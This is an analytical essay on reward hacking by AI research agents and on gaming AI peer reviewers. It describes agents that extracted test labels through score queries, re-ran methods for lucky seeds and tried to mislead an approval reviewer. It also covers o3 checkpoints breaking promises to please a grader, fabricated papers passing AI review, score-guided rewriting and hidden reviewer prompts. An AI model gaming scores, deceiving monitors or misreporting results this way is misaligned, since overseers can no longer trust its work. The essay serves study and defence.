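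An agent can use fewer queries by changing two predictions at once. If the score moves by 2/N in either direction, the agent learns both labels. If the score stays the same, one of the two predictions was right, and the agent needs another query to find out which. For items on which the agent is guessing, this averages 1.5 queries for two labels instead of two. But each score takes one of only N + 1 values, so recovering every label takes at least N/log₂(N + 1) queries, or about 100 for a test set of 1,000 items.

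Rounding the score is an obvious but weak remedy. If the server rounds to the nearest percentage point, changing one answer out of 1,000 usually has no visible effect. But the agent can keep changing predictions one at a time until the displayed score moves. The underlying score is then at a rounding boundary, where one more change either moves the displayed score back or doesn't, so each query again reveals a label.

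An agent can also exploit scores without working out any individual label. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on competition leaderboards in which the competitor submits k sets of random guesses, keeps those that are at least half right, and then submits their majority vote. The kept sets tend to be slightly better than chance on the test items by luck, and the vote combines these small advantages. The gap between the vote's leaderboard score and its true accuracy grows in proportion to √(k/n), where n is the number of labels behind the leaderboard. With 4,000 labels and 1,000 random submissions, the vote should score about 61% on the leaderboard but only 50% on new data. When Blum and Hardt ran the attack on 4,000 labels using the scoring method of Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, the leaderboard score became strongly inflated, while the final submission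 stayed close to 50% on 8,000 other items.

### Limiting what a score reveals

The defences rest on a counting argument. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) observe that if everything the analyst has learned from the hidden data fits in b bits, there are at most 2ᵇ possible histories of feedback. The chance of a misleading result is then at most 2ᵇ times what it would be for a method fixed in advance, so each bit of feedback at most doubles the risk.

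With 4,000 test items, a method fixed in advance has at most about two chances in a billion of scoring five or more percentage points too high. Each yes-or-no answer the agent gets about the test set can at most double that risk, so the risk is still below 5% after 24 answers. An exact score out of 4,000 carries about 12 bits, as much as 12 yes-or-no answers, so the same limit allows only two exact scores. This is a worst case, and an agent that makes little use of the scores will overfit much less.

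Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, displays a new score only if a submission beats the competitor's previous best by some margin η, and it rounds that score to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old best. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the displayed score can improve only about 1/η times, however many submissions arrive. Changing a single prediction rarely improves the score by η, which defeats the simplest form of label extraction. The rounding trick fails too, because the threshold moves each time the agent crosses it.

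With a suitable margin, the Ladder's error after k submissions is, with high probability, at most of order

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

The number of submissions appears only inside a logarithm, whereas the error for exact scores can grow with the square root of that number. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can do better than order √(log k / n), which leaves a gap between this limit and what their method achieves.

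The guaranteed error bound grows slowly with the number of submissions, but it is large to begin with. With 4,000 labels, 1,000 submissions and the best choice of margin, Blum and Hardt's theorem guarantees with 95% confidence that the displayed best score is within about 0.22 of the truth, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a million submissions, the bound rises to 0.26. The Ladder did far better in practice. Under the random-guess attack, its error was no larger than luck alone would produce among that many guesses, and when Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest, the rankings barely changed. Those tests used a version that sets its own margin through a significance test, which they describe as mainly heuristic.

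Dwork and colleagues' method, Thresholdout, answers questions about every method the analyst tries, not just the best so far. The analyst works freely on training data. For each question, Thresholdout compares the result on the training data with the result on the holdout, the hidden data reserved for checking. If the two agree to within a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training result, so the analyst learns only that they agree. Otherwise, it returns the holdout result with some noise added. It stops answering after a fixed number of disagreements.

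To answer m questions to within τ, with probability β of any failure, the holdout needs a number of examples of order

(ln(m/β) / τ²) · min{B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}.

The first factor is what m questions fixed in advance would need, and the second is the increase required because the analyst can adapt. The number of questions can therefore be exponentially large in the size of the holdout, provided that few of them overfit. However, the constants are large. For 1,000 questions, a tolerance of five percentage points and 95% confidence, the theorem as stated needs about 7 million holdout examples even with the smallest budget, compared with about 2,100 if the same questions were fixed in advance. The result is therefore more useful for guiding design than for certifying a test set of ordinary size.

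Both guarantees assume that the test items are independent draws from the population of interest. If each competitor has its own best score to beat, the Ladder also assumes that each has only one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of labels needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Nine research agents that share their findings are in effect one competitor with nine accounts. Giving the team a single ladder avoids this problem.

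These methods also can't show that the agent earned a high score by doing the intended task. Like any test on fresh data, they show only that the score would recur on new items of the same kind.

### Nine agents and an unlimited supply of scores

Both kinds of trouble appeared in the study that Wen and colleagues published in April 2026. Their agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. It stands in for the problem of humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the performance gap recovered,

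PGR = (A − W) / (C − W),

where W is the weak teacher's accuracy, C is the accuracy the strong student reaches when trained on true labels, and A is its accuracy under the method being tested. A PGR of 0 means no improvement on the teacher, and 1 means that the method did as well as true labels.

The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion. The student's main task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. They then started nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, each in its own sandbox with a different, deliberately vague direction to explore. The agents shared a forum and a store of code. The researchers had removed the true labels from the sandboxes, so the agents sent their predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR. They could do this as often as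 they liked. The agents reached 0.97 after five days, 800 agent-hours and about $18,000.

The best methods were not trivial. One that scored 0.93 looked for a direction inside the student that separated true from false without using labels, gave more weight to training examples where that signal agreed with the teacher, and combined 16 separately trained copies of the student. But 0.97 is the best of a long series of scores on data that the agents queried throughout. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set had in effect become a validation set, which is data used to choose among methods.

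The agents also found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Besides picking lucky seeds, they extracted labels much as described above: they estimated which five test items they were least sure of, tried both answers for each while leaving the other predictions unchanged, and kept whichever scored higher. On a mathematics task, where the student had to judge whether an answer was right, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and ignored the teacher. On a coding task, agents wrote tests, ran the programs and read off the results. The researchers had mixed programs from several models so that no one model's style would give the answers away, but the agents grouped the programs by model and worked out which groups were more often correct.

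| Hack | Source of the advantage | Dependence on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best seed | Luck on the test items | Complete |
| Extracting labels | The answer key, through the score | Complete |
| Choosing the most common answer | A pattern in the dataset | Slight |
| Grouping programs by author | A pattern in the dataset | Slight |
| Running the programs | The programs themselves | None |

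None of the researchers had predicted these hacks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. The hacks vary considerably in how much damage they do. Extracting five labels gains very little: if the test set had 1,000 items and the agent had been guessing on those five, it would get two or three more right, raising its score by about a quarter of a percentage point. But extracting labels reveals more about the agent than seed picking does, because the agent has to work out how the server computes its score.

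Running the programs, by contrast, may yield nearly perfect predictions that would be just as good on fresh programs, so neither the Ladder nor Thresholdout would detect a problem. But the claim based on the score, that a weak model has successfully supervised a strong one, would be false. Testing on a different kind of data doesn't necessarily expose this either. Wen and colleagues found that methods exploiting patterns in the mathematics and coding datasets still did well on out-of-distribution tests, which used different or harder problems, so they ran the main search on the chat data, which was harder to hack.

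Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight, at around ten across hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents used their submissions more carefully and the same hacks appeared. This is unsurprising, since extracting five labels takes only about five extra queries. Even ten exact scores would carry far more information than the worst-case guarantee allows, so the tight limit probably worked by making each submission too valuable to use on tricks.

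### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

Anthropic's own summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), says the researchers detected and disqualified the hacked entries. Disqualifying entries removes the hacks they recognised but doesn't correct for ordinary selection on the test scores, so performance on other tasks is better evidence than those scores.

The researchers applied the two best methods from the chat task to mathematics and coding, where they could tune settings but not change the method. The better one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on coding. Wen and colleagues attribute that failure to its reliance on the student's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

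Lucky seeds and labels extracted from the chat data could not have produced a score of 0.94 on mathematics, so the agents had found at least one method that partly worked as intended. The tuning leaves a small doubt, because it may have let the new test scores influence the result.

The trial at production scale is harder to interpret. A method tried on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training infrastructure gained half a point on a chat helpfulness task, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes it as the agents' most effective method, but in their technical report Wen and colleagues call it one of the top-performing ideas and give its score in the original search as 0.78. If the report is right, the trial did not test the method that scored 0.97. Wen and colleagues also suspect that they drew too weak a signal from the base model, because they asked it only for a one-token choice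 between two responses. This single null result doesn't show that the agents' methods fail at scale, but there is no evidence yet that they succeed.

### What changed in the follow-up

In August 2026, a follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, closed some of these routes. Its agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

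The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions, and a separate evaluator ran the tests, so the agents had no individual answers to change. Each method's score was the geometric mean of its results on three to five benchmarks, so a gain on one benchmark could not make up for a failure on another. The evaluator also disqualified methods that damaged the model's general abilities, and a further benchmark stayed hidden from the agents. On all ten problems, the leading method beat the untrained model on that hidden benchmark.

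Before any training run, an automated reviewer (another copy of Claude Opus 4.8) read the code. It rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of the agent itself or any other frontier model. A second check compared the code with a short paper in which the agent had to describe its method before seeing any result. The agents knew the rules from their briefing.

After each run, another monitor searched the full record of the agents' work, including their reasoning, for signs of cheating. It flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases the agent reran an unchanged method hoping for a better score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases the agent built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved proposals. Some cases fell into more than one category. Chen and colleagues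 quote an agent that recognised that its plan was essentially what a sycophancy benchmark does, then decided it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern" by varying the wording.

These eight attempts are the clearest evidence in either study that an agent modelled a particular verifier. In the April study, an agent with unlimited submissions might have thought it was allowed to extract labels to raise the score. Here the agents knew the reviewer would reject their plan and considered how to describe it to avoid rejection.

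The re-runs are less sinister but probably harder to prevent by review. Approval applied to a specific piece of code, so an agent could re-run an unchanged method without making a new argument for it. A rule like the Ladder's, which ignores small improvements, would deal with many re-runs, as would counting how often an agent submitted the same method.

Only one flagged method reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky re-run of a method that already worked well. None of the 13 to 18 attempts to copy a format or mislead the reviewer got that far. This is only weakly reassuring, because the ten leaderboards have 30 top-three places in total, so only about 1.9% of all methods could reach one. Even if cheating had no effect on a method's chances, there would be at least a 70% chance that none of these attempts placed.

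### What the monitor's count shows

The monitor divided each record into chunks, and a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, scored each chunk for suspicion from 1 to 5. A score of 4 anywhere flagged the whole record. Claude Opus 4.8 then read each flagged record in full to confirm the finding. With r for the true share of records that contain cheating, s for the share of those that the whole procedure catches, and f for the share of clean records it wrongly confirms, the expected share of confirmed cases is

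rs + (1 − r)f.

The study observed a cheating rate of 2.4%. If the procedure never flagged a clean record, the true rate is 2.4% divided by the share of cheating that the monitor catches. The true rate is then 3% if the monitor catches four-fifths of the cheating, 5% if it catches half and 24% if it catches a tenth. The count of 39 can't be used to estimate that share. Estimating it would require planting known cases of cheating in such records and counting how many the monitor finds.

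A score of 4 also covered clear attempts to cheat that the agent later abandoned or the reviewer blocked, so the share of methods in which an agent completed a cheat could be below 2.4% even if the monitor missed nothing.

Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its misbehaviour in its reasoning. That is a reasonable argument for this model, and the quoted passages are frank, but they come only from cases the monitor caught. Another agent could have re-run a method in the same way, written that it was checking the result's reliability, and appeared careful. The finding that no disguised attempt placed highly has the same weakness, because an attempt that fooled both the reviewer and the monitor would be among the 1,562 unflagged methods. The agents, the reviewer and the final stage of the monitor were all Claude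 Opus 4.8, so they may well have missed the same things.

Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on reward might pick out favourable runs or tamper with the scoring. The count is good evidence that open cheating was uncommon among the agents they studied and did not determine the reported results. It is much weaker evidence of how often an agent that tried harder to avoid detection would cheat.

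### Testing for beliefs about the grader

The claim that an agent explicitly models its verifier needs its own evidence, separate from evidence of exploitation. Such modelling does not always appear in transcripts. When Højmark and colleagues tested two checkpoints from o3's training on tasks designed to reveal reasoning about a grader, the models wrote about a grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at one in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model acted to suit a grader without mentioning it.

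Asking a model directly is no better, because a capable model may recognise a test if the prompt states that the grader prefers one thing and the user another. GPT-5.5 did so in one of the paper's examples and chose the user's preference. Højmark and colleagues therefore gave their two copies of each model opposite beliefs through training documents instead of the prompt. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. For each belief, they used about 4,600 invented documents, such as news articles, memos and training manuals. The documents described what people or graders wanted but not how any model had behaved, so the model had no example to imitate.

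The design has to set the grader against someone else, because beliefs spread. In early experiments, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents claiming that EU law required a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must support EU law and adopted the style. A model that learns only what graders reward might similarly infer that users want the same thing and follow the grader's preference out of helpfulness. With R₁ for how often a feature appears in the copy that believes the grader wants it, and R₂ for how often it appears in the copy that believes the grader wants the opposite, the measure is

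ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂)).

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. Log odds make it possible to compare features that start out common with those that start out rare.

The researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it identified the right target for all three. It was less successful with the user-pleasing model on the other three evaluations, where the results leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues blame weak training of that model, which is plausible because the underlying model already leaned towards the grader. The mismatch is still a reason to trust changes in the measure more than its absolute level.

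The main results are changes during o3's training. The upward trend was specific to the grader, since the balance among the other authorities changed much less over the same four checkpoints. The trend was clear on two of the four main coding evaluations and mixed on the other two.

The test of honesty produced a more striking difference. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the task. When the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, a late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time. When the documents said the reverse, it did so 9% of the time. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap in log-odds grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

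The late checkpoint already broke promises before it read any of the documents, and believing that graders reward task completion barely changed how often it did so. The belief that graders reward honesty had a large effect and made the model keep its promises.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to alter the test files. On short Python tasks, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. The documents never mentioned tampering with tests, so the models had learned something broader than that behaviour. The extent seems to depend on the model, and the larger effect in gpt-oss-120b matched Redwood's impression that the training had affected that model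 more strongly.

These results are good evidence that training can make a model's behaviour depend on beliefs about its grader, even when the model also has beliefs about what its developers want. One transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, gives more direct evidence of intent than a false positive rate could. In it, a late checkpoint described its plan as "explicit deception" and then carried it out.

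The experiments do not show why a model wants to satisfy the grader. By design, the measure does not distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect another aim, such as avoiding modification. Redwood Research argues in *Fitness-Seekers* that some related motives are at least as plausible as wanting a high score on the current task. These motives could lead to different behaviour once oversight ends. A model that values approval for its own sake has none to seek when no grader is present, while one that used approval as a means may pursue its original aim.

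The upward trend comes from a single training run, using checkpoints that had received no safety training, so it does not describe the released o3. Training on thousands of invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. Most of the tasks were short programming exercises, and Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that these are very different from long projects such as automated AI research, where an agent has far more opportunity to learn what its verifier accepts.

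## Persuasive but unsound write-ups

In most of the studies so far, the agent submitted something a program could score, such as an answer or a trained model. But much research is checked as a written paper. An AI reviewer that reads only the paper has to rely on the author's description of the work, so an agent can improve its chances by making that description more persuasive.

Persuasion here means anything that makes a claim more likely to be accepted without making it more likely to be true. Examples are inventing a result and presenting a weak result as a strong one. Good exposition does not count as persuasion because it helps sound papers more than unsound ones.

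A reviewer who sees only the text can't always tell a sound paper from an unsound one. A table of averages and error bars from ten training runs looks just like an invented one. Such a table is evidence of soundness only if it is harder to produce for an unsound paper. Suppose 80% of sound papers include careful ablations (experiments that remove one part of a method to see what it contributes) and 20% of unsound papers do. Finding them multiplies the odds that a paper is sound by four. If a language model makes convincing ablations so easy to add that 80% of unsound papers include them too, finding them no longer changes the odds. This is presumably why Luo and colleagues' auditor did much better with access to code and run logs.

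### A writer that runs no experiments

In *BadScientist* (October 2025), Jiang, Feng and colleagues tested how far an agent can get on presentation alone. They took the first version of The AI Scientist, kept its basic writing instructions and removed the experiments. Their agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, received a topic in AI research, invented results, made figures from them and wrote a complete paper. They told it to follow either one of five strategies or all five.

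Three other OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed each paper once, and the panel's score was the average of their overall ratings. To set an acceptance cutoff, the researchers ran the panel on 200 real ICLR 2025 submissions, sampled to match the conference's spread of scores and outcomes. A cutoff of 7 gave the acceptance rate closest to the conference's actual 31.7%. They also used a looser cutoff of 6.67, above which they estimated that human reviewers would be at least as likely to accept a paper as reject it. If each model's rating is a whole number, the two cutoffs differ by one point from one reviewer.

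| What the writer did | Accepted at 7 | Accepted at 6.67 | Papers on which any reviewer raised an integrity concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed unusually large gains | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Chose flattering comparisons, left out variance | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Added precise-looking statistics and ablations | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polished consistency and layout | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
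| Included a proof with a hidden gap | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

Jiang and colleagues' headline figure of 82.0% is the best strategy's acceptance rate at the looser cutoff. The results at the stricter cutoff are more informative, because there the panel accepts about 32% of real submissions. It accepted fabricated papers at least that often under every strategy, and twice as often when they claimed large gains. If 5% of a conference's submissions were fabrications claiming large gains, this panel's review would raise their share to about 10% of accepted papers.

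The study is less informative about which strategy matters, because the writer never produced papers that used none of them. The polished paper, at 44.0%, is the closest to a plain fabrication. Using all five strategies did worse than only claiming large gains and drew more suspicion, so the strategies' effects evidently aren't simply additive.

The models are now old. OpenAI released the three reviewers in April 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Newer reviewers may read more critically, and newer writers can probably fabricate more consistently, so the 2025 acceptance rates are weak evidence of how a current pair would perform. OpenAI also made all four models, which may have helped the writer if models rate text like their own more highly.

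### Doubts that did not affect the score

Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5 check each review for concerns about integrity. Among the reviewer models, o3 raised such concerns on 26% to 51% of papers, depending on the strategy, while the other two never did so on more than 8.2%.

Reviewers often raised a concern about a paper but still gave it an accepting score. Under three of the six set-ups, o4-mini did this every time it raised a concern, but the percentages imply only two to five such papers in each set-up. The evidence from o3 is better because it raised a concern on roughly 180 papers. It gave about a third of them an accepting score.

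Jiang and colleagues recommend making the concern binding, so that a flagged paper can't pass unless a senior reviewer overrides the flag. At the stricter cutoff, this would still let through at least a quarter of the papers claiming large gains, since 67% scored high enough and only 39.5% drew a concern from any reviewer. It would also hold up honest work. On a later test set, half real submissions and half fabrications, the ordinary panel raised a concern on 57.3% of papers. That rate is higher than for any of the fabrication strategies, which suggests that the panel doubted real papers at least as often as fabricated ones.

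The researchers tested two defences on this mixed set of 100 papers. In the first, each reviewer had to add a verdict on fabrication to its review and quote its evidence. The share of papers with a concern rose to 86.0%, but the share accepted at the stricter cutoff also rose, from 28% to 44%. These figures don't separate real papers from fabricated ones, so some of the extra acceptances may have been deserved. In the second, the model gave only the verdict, without a review.

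| Model | Task | Fabricated papers flagged | Real papers flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Review and verdict | 82% | 45% | 67% |
| o3 | Verdict only | 98% | 84% | 57% |
| o4-mini | Review and verdict | 0% | 8% | 46% |
| o4-mini | Verdict only | 64% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1 | Review and verdict | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | Verdict only | 24% | 12% | 56% |

Guessing would be right half the time, and with 100 papers, five of these six results are indistinguishable from guessing. Only o3, when it also wrote a review, did better than guessing, but not by enough to act on its verdicts. If one submission in ten were fabricated, only about 17% of the papers it flagged would be fabricated.

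Jiang and colleagues also proved a bound on how often a panel of M reviewers makes the wrong decision:

P(wrong decision) ≤ exp(−Mγ² / (2σ² + ⅔(b − a)γ)).

Here γ is the distance between the paper's expected score and the cutoff, σ² is the variance of a single review, and scores run from a to b. The bound shrinks exponentially as M grows, but it covers only random error, because a decision counts as wrong only if it differs from what the same reviewers would decide on average over many readings. The experiment shows a systematic error. If reviewers score a fabricated paper above the cutoff on average, adding more such reviewers makes its acceptance more certain.

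The writer had no information about its reviewers and received no feedback from them. Jiang and colleagues excluded optimisation against the review, hidden instructions, and collusion between writer and reviewers. Only the researchers modelled the verifier, when they chose strategies they expected to work. The acceptance rates therefore measure how well a fabricator can do with only a general sense of what a good paper looks like. They don't show whether an agent would fabricate unprompted, or how much better it would do if it could learn from its reviews.

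### Rewriting the abstract

Several studies from 2026 address the second of those questions by keeping the research fixed and changing only how the paper presents it. In most of them, the rewriter learns from an AI reviewer.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, changed only the abstract, about 3.5% of a conference paper's text. They describe the author's problem as finding a version x′ of the paper x that maximises the AI reviewer's score f(x′), subject to

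|V(x′) − V(x)| ≤ ε,

where V is the score that careful human experts would give and ε allows for the noise in human review. A second constraint requires the new text to read like ordinary scientific prose. The author is looking for changes that experts would ignore and the AI reviewer would not.

In each round of the search, a language model writes four versions of the abstract, and the AI reviewer scores the paper six times with each. The best version becomes the starting point for the next round if it scores higher than the current one. Five rounds take about five minutes and cost about a dollar. The researchers tried three styles: rewording the abstract without changing its meaning, writing a new one from a summary of the paper, and overclaiming.

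The test used 80 rejected conference papers, half written by humans and half by AI. Each paper received eight reviews before the rewrite and eight after. A rewrite succeeded if the average score rose by a statistically significant amount. About 38% of papers met this standard, counting the best of the three styles. Successful rewrites gained an average of 1.31 points on a ten-point scale with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini.

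Those figures need some discounting. Each paper had three chances to pass a test with a 5% error rate, so luck could produce successes on up to 15% of papers. The reported gains also exclude papers where the rewrite failed. If those papers' scores stayed the same on average, the gain over all papers was about half a point for Gemini and a third of a point for GPT-5.4 Mini. Li and colleagues also report that more than 60% of papers got some increase, but this is weak evidence of any effect, because at least one of three tries would beat a single baseline by chance up to three-quarters of the time.

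There are still more significant successes than luck would produce. Ratings for soundness and contribution rose more than ratings for presentation. The new abstracts were no more fluent by a standard measure, and those in the most successful style were slightly less fluent. The reviewers rated identical experiments as sounder, not just more clearly presented, because the abstracts summarised them differently.

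Rewriting succeeded most often on clearly rejected papers, working on more than half of them compared with under 30% of borderline ones, although some unluckily low first scores would have risen anyway. On 20 published papers from *Nature Communications*, a single style of rewriting succeeded four times with Gemini and once with GPT-5.4 Mini. A test at the 5% level would produce about one success in 20 by chance. These papers were about twice as long as the others, so the abstract was a smaller part of what the reviewer read.

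This experiment assumes that experts would be indifferent. That is plausible for an abstract that keeps its meaning, but an expert who noticed the exaggeration in the overclaiming style might well mark the paper down.

*Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Kaneko, 2026) found that simple paraphrasing barely raised the scores of papers from five AI conferences, while paraphrasing guided by an AI reviewer's scores raised them consistently. This suggests that most of the gain comes from the feedback rather than from rewording by a language model.

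### Rewriting the whole paper

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, gave a language model a paper's source file and one AI review of it, and asked for a complete rewrite in a single pass. They call this "paper laundering", and it cost about 25 cents a paper. They rewrote 60 submissions to ICLR 2026 using four prompts and two rewriting models, then had three AI reviewers score the results: GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across the 24 combinations of prompt, rewriting model and reviewer, scores rose by an average of 0.45 on a scale of 1 to 10, and the rise was significant in nearly every one.

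Most of the edits were stylistic. The rewriters added hedges such as "may" and "suggests" and emphatic words such as "robust". Other edits added interpretations that the experiments did not support. Those edits can make a paper less sound while raising its score, and they mean that this experiment doesn't cleanly separate presentation from content.

Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, separated presentation from scientific content more strictly by dividing each paper's source into three zones. Their system could freely rewrite the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion, as long as it added no unsupported claims. It could rephrase the description of methods and results but not alter the facts. It could not change data, tables, figures, equations or proofs.

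The system then revised each paper in up to eight rounds. In each round, it collected several AI reviews, listed the recurring complaints and compliments, chose from more than 20 strategies for responding to them, edited the paper and asked for new reviews. It kept a revision only if the reviewer judged the strengths greater and the weaknesses not much worse, and gave the paper a better overall assessment. The test papers were more than 500 recent preprints with middling scores.

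On average, 75.1% of papers gained at least a full point, and the mean gain was 1.21 points out of ten. With Claude Sonnet 4 as reviewer, the average paper rose from 3.80 to 5.27, with Sonnet 4.5 from 4.18 to 5.42, and with GPT-5-mini from 5.12 to 6.03. Yang and colleagues also ran simpler methods on a subset of the papers:

| Method | Gain, Sonnet 4 | Gain, Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One rewrite of the whole paper | +0.33 | +0.25 |
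| Score-guided rewriting of the abstract | +0.46 | +0.27 |
| Repeated revision with no adversarial aim | +0.90 | +0.55 |
| The full system | +1.53 | +1.02 |

The third row matters most for research agents. An agent that only revised its paper repeatedly in response to reviews, without being told to game anything, got more than half of the full system's gain. Many research agents already revise their drafts against a built-in AI reviewer, so they may learn to suit that reviewer without anyone intending it.

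### What moves an AI reviewer

Yang and colleagues found that the system improved the reviewer's view of a paper's strengths more reliably than it resolved criticisms. The reviewer's view of the strengths improved in 86.1% of rounds, but when the system tried to answer criticisms, the reviewer judged the weaknesses more severe in 31.6% of rounds. Harsher criticism did not always prevent a higher score, since the criticism had also become harsher in 15.8% of the rounds where the overall score rose. BadScientist's reviewers similarly sometimes voiced a concern and then gave an accepting score.

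Ordinary polishing did little. Across all rounds, the system kept 30.8% of its revisions. It kept 49.3% of those that repositioned the paper among earlier work, 44.9% of those that expanded the discussion, and 40.0% of those that removed self-critical remarks, but only 27.8% of those that polished sentences. Removing self-critical remarks is another case of cutting caveats, and it leaves the reader with a less accurate picture even though every number stays the same.

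In one case the researchers followed in detail, a paper tested five methods on two datasets and scored 3, a rejection. The reviewer complained that two datasets were too few. The revised paper described the same two as "complementary data regimes", and the reviewer repeated the phrase as a strength. The revision also disclosed selected limitations, and the new review criticised those instead of several weaknesses from the first review. Of the six original weaknesses, the new review dropped three and softened three. The score rose to 6, a weak acceptance, with no new experiments.

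However, when a paper's weaknesses came from real gaps in the experiments, such as tests on only one dataset, its score tended to level off at around 5.0 to 5.5, with most of the gain in the first few rounds. The reviewers therefore still took some account of the evidence, and these papers usually fell short of acceptance.

That limit protects against authors who won't invent data, but a writer like the one in *BadScientist* could fill the gap with a fabricated second dataset. None of these studies gives a fabricating writer repeated feedback from its reviewers, so they don't show how high the acceptance rate would go if one did. The rewriting studies also measure changes in score, not false acceptances. The papers they used were mostly rejected or middling, but nobody has shown that their claims were false, and some may have deserved the higher score.

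### Hidden instructions

Some authors have used a cruder method, hiding text in their manuscripts, for instance in white letters, that tells any AI reviewer to write a favourable review. This can work, but it is much easier to stop than revision that changes only a paper's presentation. Software can search for text in the file that does not appear on the page, and an author caught with such an instruction has no innocent explanation, because it serves no purpose for human readers. Baumann and colleagues note that most conferences forbid the practice and reject papers that contain it. Presentation-only revision is hard to prohibit even if an organiser could detect it, because conference rules generally allow authors to use AI to improve their writing.

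### The case for AI reviewers

The strongest recent evidence in favour of AI review comes from *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026). The study used 134 human reviews of 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts well to comment on drafts before journal submission. Former journal editors said these reviews were among the best they had seen. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same manuscripts, and GPT-5.5 compared the human and AI reviews of each manuscript without being told which was which.

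King and Worthington report that the AI judge ranked the AI review above the human one in 87% to 100% of pairs, both overall and on every aspect of reviewing they considered. The AI reviews contained about a third as many incorrect claims as the human reviews and cited no invented sources. To check the AI judge, three former editors each compared ten pairs blind. They chose the AI review in 26 of their 30 judgments (Turner, 2026, *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*).

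Heng Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that AI models reason similarly, so an AI judge may favour an AI review. Li also objects that the editors did not read the papers closely enough to judge the reviews' scientific depth. The first objection is somewhat weaker because the human reviews still lost after King and Worthington had them rewritten in the AI's style. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) also reports that the judge still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs when it could see the whole manuscript. The second objection stands, and ten pairs of reviews are a small sample however many editors read them. Even so, taste does not easily explain the AI reviews' lower rate of incorrect claims.

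A much larger trial took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference, in autumn 2025. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote one clearly labelled AI review for each of 22,977 papers, for less than a dollar each. The system checked a paper's argument, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate stages, and it could run code and search the web. In 5,834 survey responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage, 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2, was in identifying technical errors.

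The same respondents thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors and to dwell on minor issues. In written comments, they most often complained that the AI reviews judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly. People chose whether to answer the survey, so the averages may not represent the whole conference. Still, the results suggest that AI reviewers can read papers competently, and they may already be the better choice for an author who wants to know what is wrong with a draft.

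### Good reviews of ordinary papers

We probably can't infer much from this about a paper that someone has optimised against the reviewer. King and Worthington's manuscripts date from 2019 onwards, and many of the human reviews of them predate ChatGPT. Most of their authors were writing for human colleagues and had no reason to search for whatever an AI reviewer likes. A reviewer can do very well on such papers and still have a weakness that only a search would reveal, as Lyu and colleagues' fine-tuned judge did.

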